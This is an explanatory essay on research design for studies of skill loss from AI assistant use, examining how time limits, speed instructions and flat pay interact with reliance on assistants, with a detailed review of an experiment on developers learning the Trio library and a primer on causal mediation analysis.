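# Separating time pressure from AI reliance in studies of skill loss from assistant use

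## What studies of AI and skill loss measure, and where time enters

Researchers have begun to test how using AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude affects people's own abilities. Several experiments have found that people who complete a task with an assistant later do worse without it than people who never had one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but on a later exam without it, the same students scored 17% lower than students who had practised alone.

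Not every experiment finds a deficit. Fan also describes one, by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites another that detected no lasting effect in either direction. In many of these experiments, participants also had a time limit, were told to be quick, or earned a fixed fee however long they took. Hurrying can itself impair learning, so where there is a deficit, it could come from the assistance, the pressure to finish, or both together.

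### The standard design

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. For example, a fraction-solving experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) began by randomly assigning 354 people, 191 to a group with an AI assistant and 163 to a control group without one. Because chance rather than preference decides who gets the assistant, the groups start out alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else.

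In the practice phase that followed, everyone worked through the same series of 15 fraction problems, and the AI group had access to the assistant for some of them. They could use it however they liked, without penalty, and could get a solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then took the assistant away for the unassisted test, a set of problems that the AI group had to solve alone, as the control group had done from the start. The key comparison is between the two groups on this test, where the AI group did worse and gave up more readily.

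Such a design randomly assigns access to the assistant, but participants still decide how much to rely on it, meaning how much of the thinking they hand to it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gained some control over reliance in a logic-puzzle experiment by varying the cost of each request to the AI. Participants made more requests when requests cost less.

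A gap between two groups at the end also does not show which group changed. The fraction researchers chose their task partly because people get better at it with practice. If the control group improved by doing the early problems itself while the AI group stayed the same, the final scores would differ even though nobody had lost any skill. A test before the practice phase helps show which group changed, and Wu and colleagues had their participants solve puzzles before, during and after the period with AI.

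### How large a deficit is

Researchers score their tests in different ways, so to compare results they convert them into a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. The usual measure of effect size, Cohen's d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

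In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz afterwards and the other group 67% (d = 0.738). These figures imply a standard deviation of about 23 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average developer in the AI group did worse than about 77% of the developers without AI.

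Fan reports a d of about −0.42 for the set of trials that includes the fraction experiment, meaning the average assisted person fell below about two-thirds of the control group. Contractor and Reyes found a gain of 0.27 SD, which puts the average assisted student above about 61% of unassisted students.

Percentages are a poorer guide than Cohen's d. The mathematics students' 17% is a proportion of the control group's score, whereas the developers' 17 is a difference in percentage points, equal to about a quarter of the control group's average. Cohen's d also has a weakness, since the same 17-point difference would give a larger d if participants' scores varied less. But it makes it easier to plan a study's size, because halving the d a study must detect roughly quadruples the number of participants it needs.

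### Why good assisted work is no evidence of learning

An AI group that solves more practice problems may also learn more, but practice scores cannot show whether it did. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as what one can observe during or immediately after practice, which fluctuates, and learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later recall and use in new situations. Performance often changes without a matching change in learning, and the reverse also happens.

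In the classic demonstration, from 1930, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end every time, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the last group made as many errors as the rats that never found food. Once the food appeared, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of the rats fed from the start. They had been learning the maze all along, but their performance had not shown it. A ladder-climbing experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork also review found a similar pattern in people. A group with little rest climbed fewer rungs in training than a well-rested group but caught up on a later test.

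An assistant can produce the opposite mismatch, high performance with little learning, because the practice score then reflects the work of both the person and the assistant. The mathematics trial had a third group whose assistant gave hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, compared with 48% in the group with plain GPT-4, but they showed no detectable deficit on the exam. Practice scores therefore did not predict how the three groups ranked on the exam. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle study, forecasts based on participants' performance with AI also overestimated their performance afterwards.

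By Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, a test given minutes after people lose access to the assistant still measures performance rather than learning. It indicates learning better than assisted work does, but a deficit on it might fade or grow within a week.

### Skill formation and skill loss

"Skill loss" suggests that someone once had a skill and has become worse at it. The developers had never used the library, so their quiz measured skill formation, the acquisition of a new ability. Journalists tend not to distinguish the two; Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, uses "deskilling" for both physicians and software engineers. Medical writers are more careful. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, uses "deskilling" for the erosion of an existing ability and "never-skilling" for the failure to develop one. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025)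 calls the latter "upskilling inhibition".

Most of the experiments measure skill formation. Fan maps 13 studies and sources of data by whether participants were using a skill they already had or building one. Eight cover only people still building a skill, five span both categories, and none covers established skill alone. The map is illustrative, not a systematic survey, but the pattern makes sense because students are easy to recruit and a single session is long enough for someone to learn something or fail to. To observe skill loss, a researcher needs skilled people, a measure of their ability beforehand, and probably months of assistant use.

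The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors in Poland carried out without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% in the three months after. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skill. It also notes that the study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. An older parallel comes from aviation, where automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

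Greengrass thinks a single unassisted test may not distinguish lost skill from skill that never formed, since in severe cases both people fail. He proposes comparing how quickly people relearn, because someone who once had the skill should pick it up faster than someone who never did. This prediction still needs testing. A simpler precaution is to recruit participants with the distinction in mind. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did this by studying doctors with different levels of experience.

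Time pressure is mostly a concern for studies of skill formation. To form a skill, a person has to study something during the task, and a time limit can prevent that. An established skill presumably fades through months of disuse, which has little to do with a time limit on one afternoon's task.

### What "time pressure" can mean

Researchers who write that participants worked under time pressure may mean several things. The time limit is the longest a participant may spend on the task. A speed instruction is a request to finish as fast as possible, whatever the limit. Flat pay is a fixed fee for the task, so someone who finishes in 20 minutes earns twice as much per hour as someone who takes 40. Time pressure itself is the shortage of time a participant feels because of any of these. Time on task is the number of minutes the participant works.

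How pressed people feel does not depend only on the time limit. *Time-pressure perception and decision making* (Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello) distinguishes deadlines from people's perception of them and compares three models of how the first leads to the second. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews evidence that people who like to examine every option feel more pressed by a given deadline than people who settle for the first decent one. To cope, some people work faster, others skip whatever looks unimportant, and a few seem to ignore the deadline. Skipping is the worrying response for learning, because people can often finish a task without understanding why the solution works.

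Suppose a trainee in an accounts office hears at 11:15 that a spreadsheet is giving wrong totals and that her manager needs it fixed before noon. The error is in a lookup formula, which she has never used before.

The time limit is noon. Without an assistant, she may spend half an hour looking for the error, run out of time and type in the right totals by hand, knowing no more about lookup formulas than before. With an assistant, she pastes in the formula and has a corrected one by 11:20, which leaves forty minutes to ask what was wrong. If the task had been bigger, the deadline might have stopped her from reading the explanation that came with the corrected formula. So a time limit can reduce learning more for the person without the assistant, and an experimenter who sets one could make the assistant look less harmful than it is.

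If the manager adds "as quick as you can", the instruction also affects the trainee when she has the assistant, because the spare forty minutes no longer seem to be hers to study in. Without the assistant, she skips the help page and tries changes until the totals come right. Flat pay can have the same effect even if nobody tells her to hurry. If she earns the same however long she takes and may leave once the sheet works, any time she spends understanding the formula shortens her lunch break, whether or not she has the assistant.

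Unlike a deadline, time on task is partly a result of using an assistant. With no deadline, a learner might spend five minutes on a practice sheet with an assistant and forty without one, and learn less with the assistant because she practiced less. (She could also cut her practice short without an assistant by giving up early.) *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that FutureEd discusses, suggests a similar pattern. It covers 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. According to Fan's summary, after ChatGPT's release students spent less time on the problems most open to AI, and their retention on supervised tests declined. When the assistant itself shortens the work, the lost time is one of the ways it affects learning (a mediator), not a rival cause.

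### Rival explanations

The simplest explanation of the deficit is that the assistant does the thinking. The trainee would have learned about lookup formulas by working out what was wrong with this one, but the assistant worked it out for her. This explanation doesn't involve time, so she should learn less even if she had all week. The puzzle results of Wu and colleagues are consistent with this, since participants who reasoned more on their own while AI was available gained more ability. But participants chose how much to reason, and those who reasoned more may have been quicker learners anyway.

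Hurry may well lower scores by preventing study, but it can explain why the group with the assistant scores lower only if it reduces that group's learning more. If both groups work under the same time limit and instructions, and hurry reduces their learning equally, both score lower and the gap between them doesn't change. The spreadsheet case suggests that a plain time limit may instead reduce learning more in the group without the assistant.

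Some direct evidence suggests that time pressure makes people hand over more of their thinking to AI. In *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 40 freelance developers built web applications with any AI tools they liked, half of them within one hour and half within four. The tools saved developers an estimated 0.451 of the steps in the work under the short limit and 0.308 under the long one (p = 0.018; if the limit had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up in about 2 of 100 such experiments). The hurried developers also reused the AI's output directly about twice as often. Yet both groups reported almost the same mental load, so the limit seems to have changed what people did more than how taxed they felt. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, average reliance on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure,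 a smaller shift in the same direction.

Time pressure raises reliance on AI, but it is still unclear whether the extra reliance reduces people's skill. Padmakumar and colleagues had no group without AI and tested developers on the code they had just submitted, not on what they could build alone. Even on that quiz, scores were only slightly lower among developers who had relied on the tools more (a correlation of −0.145).

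Finally, participants may not have been trying to learn. The manager wants a working spreadsheet, and someone doing a paid task may only want to complete it. Without an assistant, such a person often has to learn something to finish, whereas with one they can finish without learning anything. The deficit would be real, but it would tell us little about people who use the same assistant in order to learn. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were concentrated among students who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it, but the students were not assigned to either use.

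## The experiment with software developers that raised the question

The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment had a time limit, were told to work fast and were paid a flat fee. Because both groups worked under all three conditions, we cannot tell from the quiz scores how much of the AI group's deficit came from the assistant and how much from using it in a hurry. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which looks for signs of AI use in how people practise, already relies on the experiment's result as a "causal anchor" because its own data cannot establish cause.

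### The tasks, the clock and the pay

Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program work on one job while another is waiting, for instance for data to arrive. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 people through a crowd-work platform, which offers short paid jobs online. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools. None had used Trio. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years.

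After a short warm-up exercise without AI, the developers had up to 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. First they wrote a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then they wrote a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had starter code and a brief explanation of the relevant concepts, and could search the web. The 26 people in the AI group also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could produce a complete, correct solution to both tasks.

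Participants then took an unassisted 25-minute quiz on seven Trio concepts, with 14 questions worth 27 points in total. They had to find bugs, work out what a piece of code does, or explain a principle. They did not have to write code, because the researchers did not want syntax errors to affect the scores.

The researchers told all participants to finish the tasks as fast as they could, and paid each of them $150 regardless of speed or performance. Participants knew that a quiz would follow. The control group signed a pledge not to use AI, while the AI group's instructions encouraged them to use the assistant to finish as quickly as possible. This combination of time pressure and encouragement to use AI may have led some people in the AI group to hand over more of the work than they otherwise would have.

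### A gap of 15 or 17 points

The AI group scored 50% on the quiz and the control group scored 67%, a gap (d = 0.738) that would rarely arise by chance alone (p = 0.010). Both the paper and Anthropic's summary call the gap "17%", and *When the Scaffold Stays On* repeats it as a "17% reduction", but the difference is 17 percentage points.

The 17-point gap doesn't quite match the raw scores. Shen and Tamkin report that the two averages differed by 4.15 points out of 27, or 15.4 percentage points. A chart on Anthropic's page shows the control group at about 65%, which would fit the 15.4-point gap. The February 2026 revision corrected only a table of participants' backgrounds and a link, so the mismatch remains. It hardly affects the conclusion, but anyone using these figures to plan a new study should use the 4.15 points or the effect size d.

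The estimate is also imprecise because each group had only 26 people. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for d (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 0.2 to 1.3, which spans small to very large effects. Differences in programming speed before the experiment don't seem to explain the gap, because d barely changed, to 0.725, when the researchers adjusted for how long people spent on the warm-up.

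The AI group finished the Trio tasks in about 23 minutes on average and the control group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391).

The time limit complicates both comparisons. Four of the 26 controls ran out of their 35 minutes before completing the second task, while everyone in the AI group finished. Stopping the slowest controls makes the control group look faster than it would have been without a limit. It may also have lowered their quiz scores, because some questions covered a task they hadn't finished. If each of the four would have scored five points more with time to finish, the control average would rise by about 0.8 points, and the AI group's deficit would grow from 4.15 points to 4.9. The limit would then have hidden part of the deficit, as in the case of the trainee with the spreadsheet. But four people is a small number, and if the assistant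 had no effect on who finished, all four would still land in the control group about once in 18 experiments.

### What changed between the pilots

Shen and Tamkin first ran four pilot studies, with 186 people in all, and two of the changes they made had to do with time. The first three pilots had five tasks. People with the assistant finished more of them before the time limit and so met more Trio concepts, which could have raised their quiz scores even if they learned less from each task. One of the changes was to cut the tasks to two, so that both groups would cover roughly the same material.

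In the fourth pilot, with 20 people, 90% of the AI group finished the two tasks in time, compared with 60% of the control group. Screen recordings showed people in the control group losing minutes to ordinary Python problems unrelated to Trio, such as formatting text and handling errors. The researchers added hints on both for the main study, and 22 of the 26 people in the control group (85%) finished.

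Four in ten controls did not finish in that pilot, yet the controls' lead on the quiz (d = 1.7) was much larger than in the main study. It should have been small if running out of time had badly damaged their learning. Pilots this small often exaggerate an effect, and Shen and Tamkin halved the figure when they planned the main study. Still, nothing in the pilot suggests that leaving the work unfinished greatly reduced what the controls learned.

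### Secret AI use in control groups

The more basic problem in the first two pilots was that many participants in the control group used AI anyway. In the first, 35% of them copied the instructions into an AI tool and pasted back the results. Shen and Tamkin gave stricter warnings before the second, but about 25% still did it, on the quiz as well as the tasks. They then moved to another platform, where they could record participants' screens, and the recordings from the next two pilots showed no secret AI use. In the main study, 51 of the 52 participants uploaded recordings.

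Secret use during practice makes the assistant look less harmful, because some of the supposed controls are learning the way AI users do. If a share c of the control group uses AI secretly, and this affects them as much as open use would, then:

measured deficit = (1 − c) × true deficit

With 35% secret use, a true deficit of 15 points would look like about 10. Secret use on the quiz can instead make the deficit look larger. If a quarter of the controls got full marks that way instead of an honest 65%, the control average would rise by almost 9 points, and the AI group would seem to have learned less even if it had learned as much. Cheating in the AI group would offset some of this.

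Published estimates of how often online participants use AI range from 0% to 35%. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed this use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers on Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, to the workers' 712,930 study submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. But 68% of the workers had used it at least once, and they used it more in studies that took longer and paid better, as experiments on skill tend to. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so using a multiple-choice quiz doesn't prevent the problem. Workers also had little to lose by breaking the rules, since researchers paid for all 60 of the submissions in which a worker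 used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban.

So a low average rate of secret AI use across a platform doesn't guarantee that the controls in any one study worked without AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve online. The AI group did no worse than the controls on later questions without the assistant, for which participants could also earn money. Controls who secretly used AI during the task could have masked a deficit in the AI group, but probably not a large one. Even if 35% of them had done so, as in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, this would have hidden only about a third of the deficit.

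Telling people not to use AI only partly prevents it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to summarize abstracts. Directly asking them not to use AI, combined with showing the text as an image so they couldn't copy it, reduced AI use but didn't end it. Asking them to use their own words made little difference. Of the 31 workers identified as using AI by the most reliable check, only 11 admitted it, so a question at the end of a study will miss many AI users.

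Recording the screen during both the task and the quiz is a better safeguard. But if researchers discard the controls who used AI, the remaining controls would probably be more conscientious than the AI group, and the groups would no longer be comparable. Sehgal and colleagues recommend vetting workers on their record across studies, which a researcher can do before assigning anyone to a group.

### How the AI group used its time

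Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. The patterns cover 24 of the 26 people.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
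| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged 33% on the quiz. The 12 in the bottom half averaged 69%, about the same as the control group, and took no longer over the tasks (23 minutes on average, compared with 24 for the top half). Both halves had more than ten minutes to spare, so most AI users had time to study within the limit. If hurrying did hurt the AI group, the speed instruction and the flat fee are more likely causes than the time limit.

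But nobody assigned people to these patterns, so better programmers may just ask better questions. Each pattern also had only two to seven people, so one unusual person can move an average a long way. In their comments, one AI user admitted to getting "lazy" and reading the introduction to Trio less closely than usual, while another blamed the time limit: "I had the desire to understand trio a lot more than I allowed myself".

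The recordings also show that the median control ran into three errors and the median AI user one. Some of these errors come from misunderstanding Trio, such as leaving out "await", the keyword that makes the program run a function and wait for its result. The quiz tested the same concepts, and the gap between the groups was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the controls learned by fixing such errors themselves. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on an analysis they had not planned in advance.

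Another comparison casts doubt on the idea that the AI group learned less because it spent less time coding. Nine AI users pasted in the assistant's code, nine retyped it, four did some of each, and four wrote most of their own. The retypers took about as long as the control group but scored no better than the people who pasted, so retyping code evidently takes time without requiring much thought.

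The other finding concerns active coding time, the minutes people spent writing code. The AI group had less active time and lower scores, which could suggest that active time produces learning, but within each group, people with more active time scored lower. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that experienced programmers code faster and already know more. A researcher who adjusted the quiz scores for active time to remove the effect of time from the comparison would therefore be adjusting partly for experience.

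### The critics

Jennifer Moore (2026), in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, objects most directly to the time pressure. She thinks the time limit and the instruction to work quickly made the experiment needlessly stressful, especially for the control group. The control group also seems to have had an editor without code completion, so in her view the study compared having tools with having none. She concludes that the study can't show whether AI harms learning.

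But if stress lowers scores and the controls were under more of it, their scores are too low and the true deficit is larger than the measured one. Her objection can explain the deficit only if struggling with poor tools taught the controls more than ordinary work would have. That could be true, in which case a good editor might also have reduced learning. A third group with code completion but no chat assistant would help test this.

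Moore also doubts that time or errors explain the control group's lead, because the people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code spent the longest on the tasks and scored lowest. This is good evidence against time but weaker evidence against errors, because those people handed their errors to the assistant. The seven who asked only about concepts also met many errors but fixed them alone, and they averaged 65%. She also finds a 17-point effect too large to believe, but the data are compatible with a true deficit of only about four points, the low end of the confidence interval.

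Graham Lee, in *Opinionated Read*, points out that participants had to learn the library and solve the problems within the same 35 minutes, and that learning was not their assigned task. He wonders what would have happened if they could have studied first, with or without AI. Most of the AI group had time left to study and chose not to, which partly answers his question, but they had been told to be fast. Lee also objects that a quiz straight after the task is a poor measure of what people retain, and only a delayed test could address that objection.

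Another of his points is much weaker. He reads the charts as showing that developers with one to three years' experience became much faster with AI without learning any less. The charts can't support this, because only four participants had so little experience, two in each group.

Sean Goedecke (2026), in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people who hand a task to AI learn less from it. His main complaint is about speed. Half the AI group retyped some or all of the AI's code, and without them the AI users were about 25% faster than the controls. But excluding them undoes the random assignment, because equally slow and methodical people remain in the control group. It also doesn't explain the quiz scores, which were just as low among the people who pasted the code. He also argues that GPT-4o was already dated, but it could solve both tasks outright, so a stronger model would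 not have made delegating them much easier.

Goedecke also suggests that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by finishing more tasks. In this experiment, the AI group got about three-quarters of the control group's score in about 92% of the time, so its score per minute was also lower.

In a later addition to his post, Goedecke agrees with another critic that participants had no incentive to learn Trio. Most of them seem to have had some interest in it, since 21 of the 25 AI users in the recordings asked the assistant for at least one explanation. We cannot tell from the data how many more explanations they would have asked for if their pay had depended on the quiz.

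### What follows about time pressure

The experiment supports some conclusions about time pressure:

- Access to the assistant lowered scores on an immediate quiz among people who had a 35-minute limit, a speed instruction and a flat fee. Random assignment justifies this claim for those conditions together.
- The time limit is an unlikely cause of the deficit, because it stopped only controls from finishing.
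- Longer work does not by itself produce more learning. Retyping code and repeatedly asking the assistant for fixes both took time, and neither went with higher scores.

It leaves other questions open:

- The deficit might shrink, grow or stay the same without the speed instruction or the limit. Nobody in the study worked without them.
- The instruction to be fast, the flat fee and the encouragement to use the assistant could each have led people to delegate. All three applied to the whole AI group, so their effects are inseparable.
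- Either group might have felt more pressed. Shen and Tamkin asked participants about difficulty, enjoyment and learning, but report no measure of felt time pressure.

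## Stating exactly which effect the study should estimate

The developers' 35-minute limit may have been a moderator, making the assistant's effect on their deficit larger or smaller, but it cannot have been a confounder. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2019), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, define confounders as factors that cause both the treatment and the outcome. The limit may well have affected the quiz scores, but it did not affect who got the assistant, because assignment was random and everyone had the same 35 minutes.

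Outside experiments, a shortage of time can easily be a confounder. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students who chose when to start using AI. A student who suddenly has less time might start using AI and also study less, so her exam scores would have fallen even without AI. The researchers answer that scores almost never fell as far among students who weren't using AI. Experimenters don't need this argument if they give both groups the same time limit. Giving the AI group less time because it is expected to work faster would make time a confounder again.

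Time on task is a mediator because the assistant changes it. After the Chinese students started using AI, their average time per homework assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) estimates that college students' learning time on the problems most open to AI fell by 26.9% in the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

An experimenter can largely prevent differences in total time between groups. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study a topic and write an essay, and nobody could leave the session early. Both groups worked for about 33 minutes, so the AI group's higher test scores can't have come from spending more time. They could have come from using the time differently, since students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and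 searching.

### Total effect, controlled effect and interaction

Let S(z, t) be the average score on the unassisted test if everyone in the study worked with or without the assistant (z) under time limit t. Then:

deficit at limit t = S(without, t) − S(with, t)

This is called a controlled direct effect because the researcher holds a second variable, here the time limit, at the same value for both groups. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the general formula with the subtraction reversed, so a deficit is negative.

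The total effect of access lets the limit be whatever it would be in practice:

total deficit = S(without, limit without the assistant) − S(with, limit with the assistant)

When an experiment gives everyone the same time limit, the total deficit equals the deficit at that limit. The two differ if access to the assistant changes the deadline, for example when a manager who has paid for an assistant starts expecting spreadsheets in twenty minutes instead of forty-five.

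The interaction compares the deficit under two limits:

interaction = deficit at the tight limit − deficit at the ample limit

An employer deciding whether to buy the assistant needs the total effect, since staff will work under whatever deadlines follow from the purchase. A teacher sets the deadline herself, so she needs the deficit at the time limit she plans to set. The interaction between assistant use and time limit matters most to a researcher who wants to know whether hurry contributes to the deficit, and estimating it requires at least two time limits.

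All three quantities concern what people can do once the assistant is gone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this a skilling effect, meaning the difference between people who had help until now and people who never had it. They distinguish it from the global effect, which compares people who still have the help with people who never did. An assistant can have a good global effect and a bad skilling effect, and an employer who never expects to lose the assistant may care mostly about the global one.

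### An invented example with four groups

Suppose researchers randomly assign learners to work with or without an assistant, under a tight or an ample time limit, and then give all four groups the same unassisted test. The scores below are invented.

| | Tight limit | Ample limit | Gain from more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| With the assistant | 45 | 66 | 21 |
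| Deficit | 15 | 6 | |

The deficit is 60 − 45 = 15 points under the tight limit and 72 − 66 = 6 under the ample one, so the interaction is 15 − 6 = 9. The last column also gives a difference of 9, since extra time adds 21 points to assisted learners' scores and 12 to the others'.

A study with only the tight limit would find a 15-point deficit but could not show that 9 of those points disappear when people have more time. Shen and Tamkin's experiment compared people with and without AI under a single time limit, which fills one column of such a table. Padmakumar and colleagues varied the limit but had no group without AI, so their study fills one row at most.

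Suppose an employer introduces the assistant and tightens the deadline at the same time, and staff scores fall 27 points, from 72 to 45. The assistant alone would have lowered scores by 6 points and the tight deadline alone by 12, so the remaining 9 arise only from the combination. It would be arbitrary to attribute those 9 points to either the assistant or the deadline, since removing either one would eliminate them.

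The interaction could also be negative. If the tight limit had lowered the unassisted learners' score to 48, because many of them ran out of time, the deficit under that limit would be only 3 points. The interaction would be −3, and a study that used only the tight limit would miss half of the deficit seen with ample time.

Even with real data, the 6-point deficit would apply only to the particular ample time limit tested, and a longer limit might shrink it further. The test also has to be hard enough that participants with ample time don't all get nearly full marks. If they do, the deficit shrinks whether or not the assistant does less harm. Estimating an interaction takes many more participants than estimating a single deficit.

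### Why adjusting for minutes can mislead

A researcher who used only one time limit might instead record how long people worked and compare those who took equally long. A diagram with four variables helps show the problem with this: the assistant, minutes spent, prior skill and test score. Arrows run from the assistant to minutes and to score because it may change both. Arrows also run from prior skill to minutes and to score because skilled people work faster and do better on tests. Another arrow runs from minutes to score. No arrow joins prior skill to the assistant because the assistant is assigned at random.

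Suppose half of each group are skilled programmers who will score 80 on the test and half are beginners who will score 50. The assistant has no effect on learning, so both groups average 65. Without the assistant, skilled programmers take 20 minutes and beginners take 40. With it, they take 10 and 20. If the researcher adjusts for time by comparing people who took 20 minutes, the comparison is between skilled programmers from the control group, who score 80, and beginners from the AI group, who score 50. The adjusted result is a 30-point deficit for the AI group, even though the assistant has no effect on learning.

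If minutes do affect learning, adjusting for them causes a second problem, because it removes the part of the assistant's effect that comes from shortening the work. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) separates these two components of the bias mathematically. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) says that adjusting for anything the treatment may have changed "is almost always a bad idea", and warns that researchers can do it without noticing. Its example is a study of how education affects wages that includes only people with jobs, even though education also affects who has a job. Dropping participants who ran out of time would be the same mistake, and Montgomery and colleagues list removing observations among the typical ways to spoil an experiment. Adjusting for skill measured before anyone gets the assistant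 is safe and makes the estimate more precise.

The bias can also favour the assistant. In the Chinese data, AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment had exam scores similar to those of non-users who took as long. Among non-users, longer homework went with higher scores, probably because diligent students took longer. If AI shortens homework for everyone, a student who uses it and still takes 55 minutes may be unusually diligent, and her diligence could hide a deficit. The similar scores therefore don't establish that AI does no harm when people put in the time.

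Strömberg and colleagues checked these students' exam scores from before they used AI and found them about average, which counts against this explanation. But the students may have had stricter parents or known better how to learn with AI. The researchers warn against reading the link as causal, and think that making the other students spend longer might not restore their learning. They calculate that the lost homework time was only 5–6% of weekly study time, while monthly exam scores fell by 20%. Students may learn more per minute from homework than from class, but the lost time is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

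### What a mediation analysis has to assume

Mediation analysis tries to split the total effect into a part that runs through minutes and a part that doesn't. Let M₀ be the minutes each person would spend without the assistant and M₁ the minutes the same person would spend with it. If S(z, m) now stands for the average score when people spend m minutes:

direct part = S(without, M₀) − S(with, M₀)

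part through minutes = S(with, M₀) − S(with, M₁)

The two parts add up to the total deficit. The difficulty is S(with, M₀), the score people would get if they had the assistant but worked for as long as they would have without it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), another textbook, lists four assumptions needed to estimate it:

- Nothing the researcher has failed to measure affects both who gets the assistant and the score.
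- Nothing unmeasured affects both who gets the assistant and the minutes.
- Nothing unmeasured affects both the minutes and the score.
- Among people with the same measured background, the minutes someone would spend in one condition reveal nothing about the score they would get, at any given number of minutes, in the other.

Random assignment of the assistant guarantees the first two assumptions. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) points out that it does not guarantee the third. Prior skill, motivation and tiredness could all violate that assumption, but randomly assigning the minutes as well would solve the problem. No experiment can test the fourth, because nobody can do the same first session both with and without the assistant. The textbook calls this assumption "fundamentally metaphysical".

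For this reason, *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) treats a sensitivity analysis as crucial. This analysis calculates how much the result would change if the assumptions were wrong. Without it, readers of a claim such as "time on task explains 40% of the deficit" cannot tell how much the figure depends on those assumptions.

Estimating the deficit at a set time limit requires much less. This deficit is a controlled direct effect, which, as *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) explains, depends on specific values of the second variable rather than on the values it would have taken by itself. If researchers randomly assign both the assistant and the time limit, the four group averages are enough to estimate it.

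### The assistant assigned and the thinking kept

An assistant changes how much of the thinking people do themselves, as well as how many minutes they spend. Fan has a useful notation for this. Z is the condition a study assigns, such as an assistant that supplies answers, one that gives hints, or one that comments on the person's own attempt. A is the resulting allocation of work, meaning which parts of the thinking the person does. Fan treats A as a profile with several components, such as planning, producing a solution, monitoring progress, checking and correcting. Someone who lets the assistant write the code but tests every line has a different profile from someone who writes the code and lets the assistant test it.

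Z influences A without determining it. A person can click through hints without thinking, or get a full answer and check it carefully. Randomizing Z therefore lets researchers estimate the effect of offering a kind of assistant, but not the effect of keeping more of the thinking, because participants chose how much to keep, for reasons that may also affect their scores. In the evidence Fan reviews, three experiments randomized Z and none randomized A. Fan regards any estimate of how much of Z's effect runs through A as exploratory, since A is a mediator and researchers measure it with error.

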